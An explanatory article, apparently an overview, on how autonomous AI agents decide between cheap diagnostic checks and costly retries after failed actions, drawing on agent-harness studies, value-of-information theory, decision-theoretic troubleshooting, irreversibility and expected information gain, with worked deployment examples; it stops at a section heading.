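# Diagnosing or retrying: how autonomous AI agents choose between cheap informative checks and costly repeated attempts

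## Agents, failed actions and the choice of what to do next

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It issues an action, such as a command to run on a computer, reads the result, and chooses the next action. People use agents to write and repair software, browse the web and handle customer service, and some actions fail in all of these settings. The agent can then try again, or first spend a little time or money finding out what went wrong.

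Suppose an agent runs a command to deploy a new version of a program to the server customers use. After ten minutes, the command stops with a message that the deployment failed and no further detail. The agent can run the command again and wait another ten minutes, or spend half a minute reading the log, the file in which the deployment software records each step. Reading the log is a diagnostic action, one whose main purpose is to gain information. Running the deployment again without changing anything that bears on the cause is a retry. If the connection to the server dropped for a moment, a retry will probably work and reading the log would waste a little time. If the credential that identifies the agent to the server has expired, every retry will fail. The better choice depends on how probable each cause is and on what the agent could do about it.

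### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model receives this text and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The software executes each requested call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. In the deployment case, the model therefore has to produce its next action from a text that contains everything that happened so far and ends with the failure message.

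The text is the agent's context, and it grows with every action. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so the software eventually has to shorten the history of a long run. Codex does this by replacing the history with a smaller set of items. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex user whose agent had edited several files when the software shortened its history and left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan, as if it had just started. An agent that loses the record of a failed deployment in this way may well deploy again for the same reason it did the first time.

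Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the spread of the recent formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering posts from early 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a harness to supply, while the task is running, the loop itself, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and controls such as limits and verification. The harness also determines how a failure appears to the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that when a model passes a tool an argument in the wrong form, the LangChain framework often raises an error that ends the run, whereas Google's Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it attempt a repair. An agent can recover from an error, or get stuck on it,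 only if the harness returns it. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of model and harness together.

A trajectory is the full record of one run. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) represents it as a sequence of triples (*r*, *a*, *o*), which give the model's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation at each step. Most of what researchers know about retries comes from reading such records.

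### What the agent cannot see

The deploying agent knows about the server only through the text its own actions return. It can't tell from a bare failure message whether the credential has expired. Reports of success have the same limitation. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

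Decision theorists call such a problem partially observable. In the standard AI treatment, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) ask how a robot should find its way around an office building where many corridors look alike and its movements sometimes go wrong. They propose that the robot maintain a belief, a probability for each place it might be, and revise it after every action and observation. A single best guess would not be enough, because an agent that is 60% sure the connection dropped has the same best guess as one that is 99% sure, but much more reason to open the log.

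A small example of theirs shows how a belief changes when an action fails. Four squares lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start on any of them. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction. If a wall blocks the way, the robot stays put. The robot moves east and does not see the goal. It is now on the second square with probability 45%, on the fourth with 45% and on the first with 10%. It moves east again and still does not reach the goal. The probability that it is on the fourth square rises to about 74%, because a move east from the second square would very likely have reached the goal. The robot is probably past the goal, so it should turn round.

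An attempt at the task also provides information. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that inform, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Similarly, a second failed deployment makes a momentary loss of connection a less likely explanation. But a retry takes ten minutes, and if it fails, it cannot show whether the cause is an expired credential or a full disk, while reading the log probably can.

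Agents built on language models fit this scheme, except that their beliefs are mostly implicit in what they do, because nothing in the harness keeps a table of probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) still models such an agent in these terms. In one of its tasks, the agent must extract an answer from a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses or whether to skip a header row. The agent can run a small test that reveals one of these facts, or it can guess, write the whole program and run it. If the program fails, its output may also contain a clue.

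### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault may be gone by the next attempt, but a persistent fault makes every identical attempt fail until somebody removes its cause. The documentation of Temporal, a platform for running automated processes, gives the persistent example of a request with an invalid email address, which will keep failing until someone corrects the address. It also describes an intermediate case, in which a service rejects requests above a certain rate and accepts them again once its counter resets, so the remedy is to wait.

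Engineers have long faced this problem in ordinary software, and they usually settle it with a fixed rule. Microsoft's *Retry pattern* lists three responses to a failed request, depending on what the error indicates: give up and report the error, retry at once, or retry after a delay. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for transient fault handling*, a "too many requests" reply or an internal server error is a typical reason to retry, while codes 401 (missing authorization) and 403 (forbidden access) indicate problems that a retry won't resolve. An expired credential would normally produce one of these two codes, so if the deploying agent had received the code itself, it would hardly need the log.

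Often, however, the visible error does not show whether a retry could work. Microsoft describes an order-processing service that has permanently failed while its callers see only a connection timeout, which looks transient. The calling program retries up to its limit and stops, then starts again when the next customer places an order. Retries can also cause harm. If a service carried out a request but failed to send its reply, a program that tries again may charge a customer's credit card twice. A deployment that failed halfway could raise similar problems, which is a reason to check first, apart from the ten minutes.

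### Forms of retry loop

A single retry is often sensible. A retry loop is a series of retries, or a short cycle of actions, that produces neither progress nor new information. Retry loops take three main forms.

In the simplest case, the agent repeats the identical action. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a step as looping when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and receives the same observation. One of their agents, which had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, searched three times for an unvisited server without ever marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, uses a cruder rule, under which an agent is looping if it calls the same tool with the same arguments on three or more consecutive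 turns, whatever the calls return. Both rules would flag an agent that asks every minute whether a deployment has finished and reads "in progress" each time, although it may simply be waiting. Where faults can clear by themselves, even an identical failure carries some information, as the robot's second step east did. An agent is stuck in a loop when it keeps repeating an action after the repetition has stopped making any difference to what it should believe.

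A trivial variation is harder to recognise than an exact repeat. The agent changes something that did not cause the failure, for example by deploying again with a longer time limit when the credential has expired. Yang and colleagues describe this as repeating a failed call without addressing its reported cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues include "semantically equivalent" actions in their definition of a retry loop, and note that verbatim repetition is easy to detect while repetition of similar actions can be hard. One difficulty is that whether a change is trivial depends on what caused the failure. A longer time limit is the right change if the server was just slow, so an observer has to know the cause to tell a retry from a repair.

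The agent can also repeat a cycle of two or more actions. It might restart the server, deploy, fail, and restart the server again. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents from their trajectories, defines a cycle as a path that returns the environment to an earlier state, and a loop as the same cycle twice in succession. Returning to an earlier state is not yet an error, since the agent may then try a different path. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that had to open a mechanical lockbox. It tried joint A, then B, then C, and repeated the sequence later in the trial. OpenHands, a toolkit for building agents, treats two alternating action-and-result pairs as one sign that an agent is stuck.

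In one real case, a Gemini-CLI user asked for an edit to a file, and the agent called a tool that replaces one passage of text with another. The passage it supplied did not exactly match anything in the file, so the tool reported zero occurrences. The agent reread the file and attempted an edit with the same defect, repeating this cycle until it reached its step limit or the user closed the session. Each time, the agent had the information from the file in its context, but its next edit did not reflect it.

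### Two opposite errors

An agent can therefore go wrong by retrying without learning, even if it runs checks. It can also go wrong by continuing to check when it should act. The deploying agent might find the expired credential in the log, but then inspect the configuration, the disk, the network and last week's logs, at half a minute each. After twenty such checks, it has spent as much time as a second deployment would have taken and still hasn't renewed the credential. In the tasks designed by Ding and colleagues, each check reduces the reward for a correct answer, and the agent receives nothing until it commits to an answer. They also observe that agents often follow fixed habits. Some coding agents, for example, begin by reading through the existing code whatever the task. A fixed habit of checking or retrying will be right on some tasks and wasteful on others.

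### Reinforcement learning and outcome reward

Developers shape such habits partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions from well-scored attempts more probable and actions from badly scored ones less probable. In the basic form of the method, nobody shows the model the correct action, so training can strengthen that action only after the model has tried it. A model that never opens the log will therefore not learn from reward alone that the log is useful. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes how developers first applied this kind of training to single answers in mathematics and coding and then extended it to agents, which take ten to a hundred or more turns per run and receive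 a response from the environment after each.

The score in this training is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent completed the task. This is easy to check, since the new version is either running on the server or not, but it doesn't show which actions mattered. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If one deployment attempt in four succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, and the successful attempt scores 0.75 above it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, every action in that attempt then gets the same credit of 0.75, including two pointless retries before the agent opened the log. In a failed attempt where the agent found the expired credential but mistyped the new one, reading the log gets the same blame as the typing error. Working out which actions deserve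 credit or blame is called credit assignment. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to score individual turns, lists too little credit for productive exploration among the faults of training on outcomes alone. Over many attempts, the average may still favour reading the log if doing so leads to success often enough.

There are several kinds of evidence on how agents choose between checking and retrying. Decision theory provides a standard for judging when a check is worth the time and effort. Controlled experiments give models small problems whose best solution can be computed, and records of agent runs show what agents do on longer, messier tasks. Training experiments and studies of harnesses test possible remedies. Incident reports and developers' own safety tests document what persistent agents have done when something blocked them.

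## When a test is worth more than another attempt

In decision theory, a test is worth running if it improves the next decision enough to justify the time and other resources it uses. An agent whose deployment has just failed can therefore compare reading the log with deploying again on a single scale, if it can estimate the probability of each possible cause and the resources each action would use.

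### The value of information

The value of information is the expected utility of the best action once the agent has seen the result of a test, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. In the deployment case the outcome is always a working deployment, so fewer minutes mean higher utility. If a test can have results *x* and the agent chooses among actions *a*, the definition is:

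value of information = Σₓ P(*x*) · maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *x*] − maxₐ E[U(*a*)]

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each possible result, and the formula averages over the results. In the second, the agent has to pick one action for all of them. The agent should run the test if the difference between the two terms exceeds the test's cost.

A test is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, even if the test removes many bits of uncertainty. For example, an agent that will renew an expired credential anyway gains nothing by learning what hour it expired.

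Free information never makes the expected outcome worse. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* present this as a basic theorem of expected utility theory: if an agent can postpone a final decision to see a free experiment that might change it, postponing is strictly better. Suppose the agent would renew the credential if it had to act now. After seeing the experiment, it can still renew the credential whatever the result, and on average it would do as well as before. If even one possible result would lead it to a better choice, its expected outcome improves. *The Value of Knowledge*, a philosophical treatment of the theorem, points out that the theorem assumes performing the experiment does not itself alter the situation. Reading a log meets this condition, but a second deployment used as an experiment may not, because it can change the server.

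Ronald Howard gave the idea its name in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal a fact it does not know, such as the lowest rival bid. That amount is the value of perfect information, and no real source of evidence about the same fact could be worth more. Real evidence is usually partial or noisy. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) developed methods for applying utility and subjective probability to sampling problems, in which a decision maker has to judge whether a sample will be worth its cost before drawing it. Such a calculation gives the expected value of sample information.

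### The deployment case in numbers

In this illustration, the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to a transient fault, 0.5 to an expired credential and 0.2 to a wrong setting after the first failure. As before, a deployment takes 10 minutes and reading the log takes half a minute. The log is assumed to always reveal the cause. If the fault is transient, each new attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Repairing the credential or the setting takes 5 minutes, and the next attempt then succeeds.

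Suppose the agent reads the log first. If the fault is transient, it deploys until a deployment succeeds, which takes 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average. Otherwise it makes the repair and deploys once, which takes 15 minutes. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.3 × 12.5 + 0.7 × 15 = 14.75 minutes.

Suppose instead that the agent retries first. The retry works with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it fails, a transient fault becomes less likely, because a persistent fault was certain to make the retry fail and a transient one had only a 20% chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a transient fault falls from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. A second retry then has only about a 0.06 chance of working, and if that fails too, a third has a 0.013 chance.

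| Retries before the agent reads the log | Probability of a transient fault if they all fail | Chance that the next retry works | Expected total cost of the plan (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24% | 14.75 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 6.3% | 21.6 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 28.6 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 35.6 |

An agent that retries three times before opening the log takes, on average, more than twice as long as one that opens it immediately. By the third failure, the retrying agent can be nearly certain that the fault is persistent, but it has taken 30 minutes to learn this and still needs to read the log.

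The log's value is the time it saves compared with the best plan the agent could follow without it. That plan is to renew the credential in case it has expired, deploy, and correct the setting only if the deployment fails again, rather than simply retry. It takes 19.05 minutes on average. If reading the log took no time, the average would be 14.25 minutes, so the log saves 4.8 minutes, and reading it takes half a minute. Because the log reveals the cause with certainty, no test of the cause could save more than 4.8 minutes here. A thorough six-minute diagnostic routine would therefore take longer than the time it saved, even though a single deployment takes more than six minutes.

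A vaguer log would save less time. If it showed that the fault was persistent but not which of the two persistent faults it was, the agent would still try the credential first and would sometimes have to deploy twice. Excluding the time spent reading the log, the expected time would be 17.25 minutes. The log would therefore save 1.8 minutes, which is still more than three times as long as it takes to read.

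### When to retry first

A simple rule decides between retrying once and reading the log immediately. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is transient, *q* the probability that a retry succeeds if it is, *R* the cost of a retry, and *c* the cost of reading the log.

If the fault is persistent, a retry made before the test is pure waste, and the agent loses *R*. If the fault is transient, the agent would have retried after the test anyway, so the early retry costs nothing extra. With probability *q* it succeeds, and the agent saves the cost of the test. Retrying first is therefore better only if the expected saving *pqc* exceeds the expected waste (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the case when

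*p* > *R* / (*R* + *qc*)

With *R* = 10, *q* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is 10/10.4, or about 96%, so the agent would have to be almost sure that the connection had merely dropped. The formula has no term for the repair, because both plans include it.

Now suppose the failed action is a web request that takes 0.1 minutes, with everything else unchanged. The threshold drops to 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The agent's estimated 30% probability of a transient fault is above this, so it should retry first. If the retry fails, the probability falls to about 8%, and the agent should then open the log. This plan is the best one here, although it saves only three seconds on average. The fixed rules in ordinary software that allow a few immediate retries are therefore often sensible for requests that take a fraction of a second, but they waste a lot of time when each attempt is a ten-minute deployment.

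Because the threshold depends on *p*, the agent has to apply the rule again after every failure. This is easier with the odds of a transient fault, *p*/(1 − *p*). Retrying first is better only if the odds exceed *R*/(*qc*), which is 25 to 1 for the deployment. Each failed retry multiplies the odds by 1 − *q*, here 0.2, so once they are too low to justify retrying, further failures can't justify it again.

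The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the test always reveals the cause. Attempts are often not independent, since a service that was overloaded ten seconds ago is probably still overloaded. An immediate retry then has a low *q*, which waiting raises, and its failure is weaker evidence against a transient fault. If the log is often empty or unreadable, a retry compares somewhat better with the test than the formula suggests, because the agent may run the test and learn nothing.

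### Troubleshooting with many possible faults

Real failures tend to have more than three possible causes, and each may have its own check. Researchers at Microsoft worked on this problem in the 1990s for printers, cars, photocopiers and gas turbines. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) define the aim as a plan of observations and repairs with the lowest expected cost. Identifying the fault is useful only insofar as it reduces the cost of the repair. They also show why computing the best plan is impractical for a large device. With just five components and three observations, the tree of possible sequences has nearly 340,000 endpoints.

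*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013, originally from 1996) sets out conditions under which the best order of checks is still easy to find. The agent should divide the probability that each component is at fault by the cost of checking it, and start with the highest ratio. Suppose a fault lies in a database with probability 0.6 and checking the database takes 30 minutes, while it lies in a configuration file with probability 0.3 and checking the file takes 5. The database is more likely to be at fault, but its ratio is only 0.02 per minute, against 0.06 for the file. If the agent starts with the database, the two checks take 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 minutes on average. If it starts with the file, they take 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26. The fault lies elsewhere with the remaining probability of 0.1, and looking for it there adds the same average time to both orders.

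The proof works by swapping adjacent checks. For two adjacent checks *i* and *j* in any sequence, let *S* be the probability that the agent reaches the pair without having found the fault. The pair's expected cost is *S*·*Cᵢ* + (*S* − *pᵢ*)·*Cⱼ* with *i* first, and *S*·*Cⱼ* + (*S* − *pⱼ*)·*Cᵢ* with *j* first. The swap doesn't affect the earlier or later checks, so *i* should come first exactly when *pᵢ*/*Cᵢ* is greater than *pⱼ*/*Cⱼ*. Any sequence that is not in descending order of this ratio contains an adjacent pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repair costs don't affect the comparison, because the agent eventually repairs the faulty component whatever the order.

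The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Exactly one component is faulty.
- A check shows without error whether its component works.
- The costs do not depend on what the agent has already done.
- The agent makes no other observations along the way.

The scheme also covers components that cannot be inspected, such as a driver file that may be corrupt. The agent replaces the component and sees whether the device works, counting the time the replacement takes instead of the time for a check. A plain retry can be treated in much the same way, as a "repair" that works with probability 0.24 and takes 10 minutes.

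Software failures often violate the assumption of a single fault. If the credential has expired and the disk is also full, renewing the credential will not make the deployment succeed, and an agent that assumes one fault may wrongly conclude that the credential was fine. The time a check takes can also depend on order, for instance when one slow login makes ten later checks nearly instant. Heckerman and colleagues handle such cases approximately, by recomputing the probabilities and costs after each step and again choosing the action with the highest ratio of probability to cost.

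The method also includes a service call, which hands the problem to someone who can certainly solve it. The agent should make this call next when 1 divided by its cost exceeds every remaining ratio. If a human engineer could fix the fault in the example above in 20 minutes, the ratio for calling the engineer would be 0.05. The agent should then check the configuration file first and call the engineer if the file is sound. This takes 19 minutes on average, compared with 20 for calling at once. The half-hour database check is not worth making, even though the database is the most likely location of the fault.

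#### Adding an observation

Some observations give information about several components at once. A driver whose car won't start may switch on the headlights to learn something about the whole electrical system. Breese and Heckerman use a one-step rule to decide whether to make such an observation. The troubleshooter calculates the expected cost of the best sequence of checks and repairs without the observation. It compares this with the cost of the observation plus the average cost of the best sequence after each possible result, and makes the observation if the second total is lower. After each step, it updates the probabilities and repeats the comparison. The earlier comparison of 14.75 minutes with the log and 19.05 without it was a calculation of this type.

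In the worked example, a computer fails to print on a network printer. Going straight to checks and repairs, beginning with whether the printer is switched on and online, takes an expected 13.62 minutes. The best simple observation is where the printer is located, but a plan that starts by finding this out takes an expected 13.71 minutes, so it isn't worth doing. The troubleshooter can also temporarily change the set-up and try to print locally, which works with probability 0.42. Success largely rules out the computer as the cause and leaves an expected 7.07 minutes of work. Failure makes a driver or another local problem likely and leaves an expected 13.83 minutes. Including 2 minutes for changing the set-up and changing it back, this plan takes an expected 12.98 minutes, the shortest of the three.

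Printing locally is an attempt at the task that also separates the possible causes. Similarly, an agent could deploy to a test server with the same credential, and success would rule out the credential as the cause. In simulated printing failures, the planner that could change the set-up needed 13.4 minutes on average, compared with 14.4 for one that couldn't. The gain is modest, though printing problems were common enough for Microsoft to ship a version of the troubleshooter, without the set-up changes, in a support kit for Windows 95.

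The one-step rule can fail when two observations are useful only together. Suppose a program fails when the version on the server differs from the version on the developer's machine. Either version number alone may reveal nothing, so a calculation that looks only one observation ahead gives both a value of zero, and the agent reads neither. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2011) compared methods that look one step ahead with a systematic search through whole sequences of tests, on five sets of diagnostic data. The systematic search produced better policies in most cases. The paper's model has only tests and a final diagnosis, with no attempted repairs, so it matches an agent's problem only in part. It still shows that careful calculation matters most when the cost of testing and the cost of a wrong diagnosis are similar.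 If tests cost almost nothing compared with a wrong diagnosis, the best policy is to run them all, and if a wrong diagnosis costs almost nothing, the best policy is to run none.

#### Evidence that goes out of date

An agent that has just repaired something also has to reconsider its earlier observations. Heckerman and colleagues use the example of a fuel gauge that reads empty. Once the driver has filled the tank, the old reading is no longer evidence of how much fuel there is, but it can still help show whether the gauge works. Filling the tank doesn't change how the gauge responds to fuel, so if it reads empty both before and after, it is probably stuck. Their model therefore has separate variables for the fuel level before and after the action, but only one for the gauge's condition. Similarly, an authentication error in yesterday's log is poor evidence about a credential the agent renewed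 this morning, while a new error after the renewal is good evidence that the renewal failed or that the credential was never the problem.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far, a failed retry has wasted only time. Some actions also destroy something, which can make a check worth far more. Suppose an agent short of disk space considers deleting a folder of old files. With probability 0.9 nobody needs them, and deleting them saves 10 minutes. With probability 0.1 somebody does, and recreating them takes a net 60 minutes. The expected gain from deleting now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes, so an agent that looks only at the average will delete. If it first asks the owner and deletes only when the files are unneeded, the expected gain is 9 minutes, so the question is worth 6 minutes. If the system instead keeps deleted files in a recycle bin, so that a mistake loses only 2 minutes, deleting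 now has an expected gain of 8.8 minutes and the question is worth 0.2. The probabilities are the same in both versions, but the question is worth more in the first because the agent can't undo the deletion.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on unspoilt land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate it with two periods and a development that nobody can reverse. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more before the second period never overstates the advantage of waiting and may understate it. Arrow and Fisher called the amount of this understatement the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to another economist, Freeman, who had argued that this value could be negative. They answer that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. Irreversibility therefore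 counts against acting now, but acting at once can still be right.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) turns this into a decision rule. The value of waiting is the value of being able to act later plus the quasi-option value, which comes from knowing more by then. An agent should act now only if the expected gain from doing so, compared with never acting, exceeds the value of waiting. In the example of the files, deleting now gains 3 minutes. Being able to delete later without having learned anything is also worth 3, and learning adds 6, so waiting is worth 9 and the agent should wait. If waiting itself wasted more than 6 minutes, for instance because other work had stopped for lack of disk space, the agent should delete now.

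According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, delaying a decision is valuable only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn. In the chapter's climate policy example, spending on emission cuts may be irreversible, but so may the warming that happens during a delay. An agent trying to restore a failed service can face a similar problem if customers keep losing data while the service is down.

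It also matters whether the agent can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann concede that if only the irreversible action yields the information, the case for taking some of that action becomes stronger. In their example, drilling an exploratory well may be the only way to find out whether an offshore oil field is worth developing. But they add that the outcome depends on how much one has to develop in order to learn. If a single well is enough, there is no need to build the whole field first. Similarly, an agent could run a doubtful command on one record, or on a copy of the database.

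The retry rule changes accordingly. Let *h* be the expected harm from retrying when the fault is persistent. The waste in that case becomes *R* + *h*, so retrying first is right only if

*p* > (*R* + *h*) / (*R* + *h* + *qc*)

The web request takes 0.1 minutes and has a threshold of 20%. Suppose that, when the fault is persistent, retrying it has a 1% chance of overwriting a customer's records. If the agent can restore them from a backup in 10 minutes, *h* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 33%. If there is no backup and the loss is equivalent to 600 minutes of work, *h* is 6 and the threshold is 94%, which makes the retry almost as hard to justify as repeating the ten-minute deployment, even though it still takes only 0.1 minutes.

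### Probabilities and costs the agent may not have

Somebody has to supply the numbers for these calculations, but the probabilities need not be exact. An agent that begins 98% sure that its deployment failed because of a transient fault will retry first, because 98% is above the 96% threshold. After one failure its probability drops to about 91%, and it should open the log. Even an agent that begins 99.9% sure should open the log after three failures. A badly wrong starting belief therefore leads to only a few extra retries if the agent updates it correctly. Overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain a long series of identical, resource-intensive retries. Such a series suggests that the agent does not update on its failures, perhaps because they have dropped out of its context, or that its updated belief does not affect what it does.

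A more serious problem is that the true cause may not be on the agent's list. A contributor to *Value of Information*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", where the model of the possibilities is complete and unbiased. The contributor argues that in choosing a career, for example, listing the options is probably harder than choosing among them. Listing the possible causes of a software fault can be hard too. If the disk is full but the agent has considered only the credential and the setting, updating with Bayes' rule will only shift probability between those two. Breese and Heckerman guard against this by adding an entry for all other faults, which a service call resolves at a fixed price. An agent could likewise reserve some probability for causes it has not thought of. Each failed repair would then raise that probability, and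 so make it more valuable to ask a person or run a broad check, such as reading the whole log.

Taking the probabilities from past cases is not enough either. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich warn that a diagnostic policy learned from a few hundred or a few thousand examples can overfit, and that the risk grows as the algorithm searches more thoroughly for the best policy. An agent working on an unfamiliar system may have no past cases. Experiments that give models explicit probabilities avoid this problem, so they test only whether the models can use those probabilities.

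Costs present a different problem, because the theory requires a single scale for comparing a minute of waiting, the price of a tool call and a customer's lost records. An agent may be able to estimate how long a deployment will take from the last one, but its context may not show what an hour of downtime costs the company or whether a backup exists. If the agent leaves such costs out, it effectively sets *h* to zero, which makes the threshold for retrying too low where a retry can do the most damage.

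## Choosing the most informative test

An agent that cannot estimate how much harm downtime or lost records would cause cannot calculate what a test is worth, but it can calculate how much the test would reduce its uncertainty about the cause of the failure, because this takes only probabilities. Statisticians have used this measure since the 1950s to choose experiments, and computer scientists use it to choose training data and diagnostic tests. An agent that uses it will often pick a good test, but may pick the wrong one when some mistakes matter much more than others.

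### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible causes have probabilities *pᵢ*, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Eight equally likely causes have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers that each halve the list are enough to identify the right one. In the deployment case, the probability is 0.3 that the fault is transient, 0.5 that it is an expired credential and 0.2 that it is a wrong setting, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits.

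The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

expected information gain = H(cause) − Σₓ P(*x*) · H(cause | *x*)

A log that always reveals the cause removes all 1.49 bits of uncertainty. A retry has a 0.24 probability of succeeding, which would show that the fault was transient and reduce the entropy to zero. If the retry fails, the entropy only drops to 1.19 bits. The expected gain from a retry is therefore 1.49 − 0.76 × 1.19, or about 0.58 bits. After one failure, the next retry would gain only 0.28 bits on average, and after two failures only 0.09. Since a retry takes ten minutes and the log half a minute, the log initially provides about 3 bits per minute and a retry about 0.06.

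A test's expected information gain also equals how much knowing the cause would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the test's result, an equivalence listed in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023). When the cause fully determines the result, the gain is the entropy of the result, so the best test is the one whose result the agent can least predict. This shortcut fails for noisy tests. A flaky check that passes or fails at random is completely unpredictable but gives no information about the cause.

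### From Lindley's measure to active learning

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in the 1940s to study communication. The statistician Dennis Lindley applied it to experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He had in mind experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he later made this measure part of a more general theory, Bayesian experimental design. In this theory, the experimenter chooses the design with the highest expected utility, and information is one possible utility.

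Information gain also has a justification in decision theory, which the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits to a 1979 paper by Bernardo. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains it with a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability for each possible cause and is scored by the logarithm of the probability reported for the true one. For this forecaster, the value of a test equals its expected information gain. Expected information gain therefore measures a test's value to someone whose only task is to report accurate probabilities, unlike an agent repairing a server.

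In active learning, a learner chooses which data to learn from. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives the example of points on a line whose labels change once, at an unknown place. The learner's best strategy is to ask for the label of the middle point, then the middle point of the half that contains the change, and so on. An agent can use the same method to find which of 1,000 successive changes broke a program. This takes about 10 tests, compared with an average of about 500 if it tests the versions in order.

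David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives three criteria for choosing data, each for gaining information about something different. All three assume that the learner's set of hypotheses is correct, and MacKay warns that this may be their main weakness. An agent whose list of possible causes omits the true one may therefore choose a test that cannot reveal it.

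### Where bits and value differ

In the deployment case, suppose the agent has no readable log but can check either whether the fault is transient or whether the setting is wrong. Checking for a transient fault gains more information, 0.88 bits compared with 0.72 for checking the setting, but it saves less time. Not counting the time the checks themselves take, it saves only 1.8 minutes, like the vaguer log in the previous section, while checking the setting saves 3.3 minutes.

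Without a check, the agent would renew the credential first, which fails mainly when the setting is at fault. Checking the setting removes that risk, but checking for a transient fault does not. After checking the setting, the agent corrects it if it is wrong and otherwise renews the credential. This reduces the expected time from 19.05 minutes to 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 17.5 = 15.75 minutes.

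The difference can be much larger when a mistake destroys something. Suppose a database has a fault with eight equally likely causes. The usual repair takes 10 minutes and works for seven of them, but for the eighth it overwrites customers' records, a loss equivalent to 600 minutes of work. A slow repair takes 60 minutes and is safe in every case. Without a test, the expected loss from the usual repair is 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 600 = 83.75 minutes, so the agent should choose the slow one. The table compares having no test with using each of two possible tests, again ignoring the time the tests take.

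| Test | Expected information gain | Expected cost of the repair (minutes) | Value of the test (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 60 | 0 |
| Halves the list of causes | 1 bit | 35 | 25 |
| Singles out the dangerous cause | 0.54 bits | 16.25 | 43.75 |

The halving test rules out the dangerous cause only half the time, and the agent needs the slow repair the other half. Testing directly for the dangerous cause lets the agent use the quick repair seven times in eight. If the quick repair were safe for all eight causes, each test would provide as many bits as before, but neither would help the agent choose a repair.

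An agent can still rank some pairs of tests without knowing what is at stake. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that test A is at least as good as test B for every decision exactly when B's result can be simulated using only A's result and, if needed, random noise. A log that names the cause of a fault is at least as good as one that only distinguishes transient from persistent faults, because anyone who reads the first can work out what the second would show. In the database example, neither test's result can be simulated from the other's, so which test is better depends on the decision.

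Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of tests unranked and ignores the resources they use. When it does rank two tests, the better one has at least as much expected information gain, so comparing tests by bits can mislead only about unranked pairs. Ranking those pairs by any single number involves a choice about what matters. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that statisticians don't universally agree on what counts as a valid measure of information.

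### The greedy rule and its guarantee

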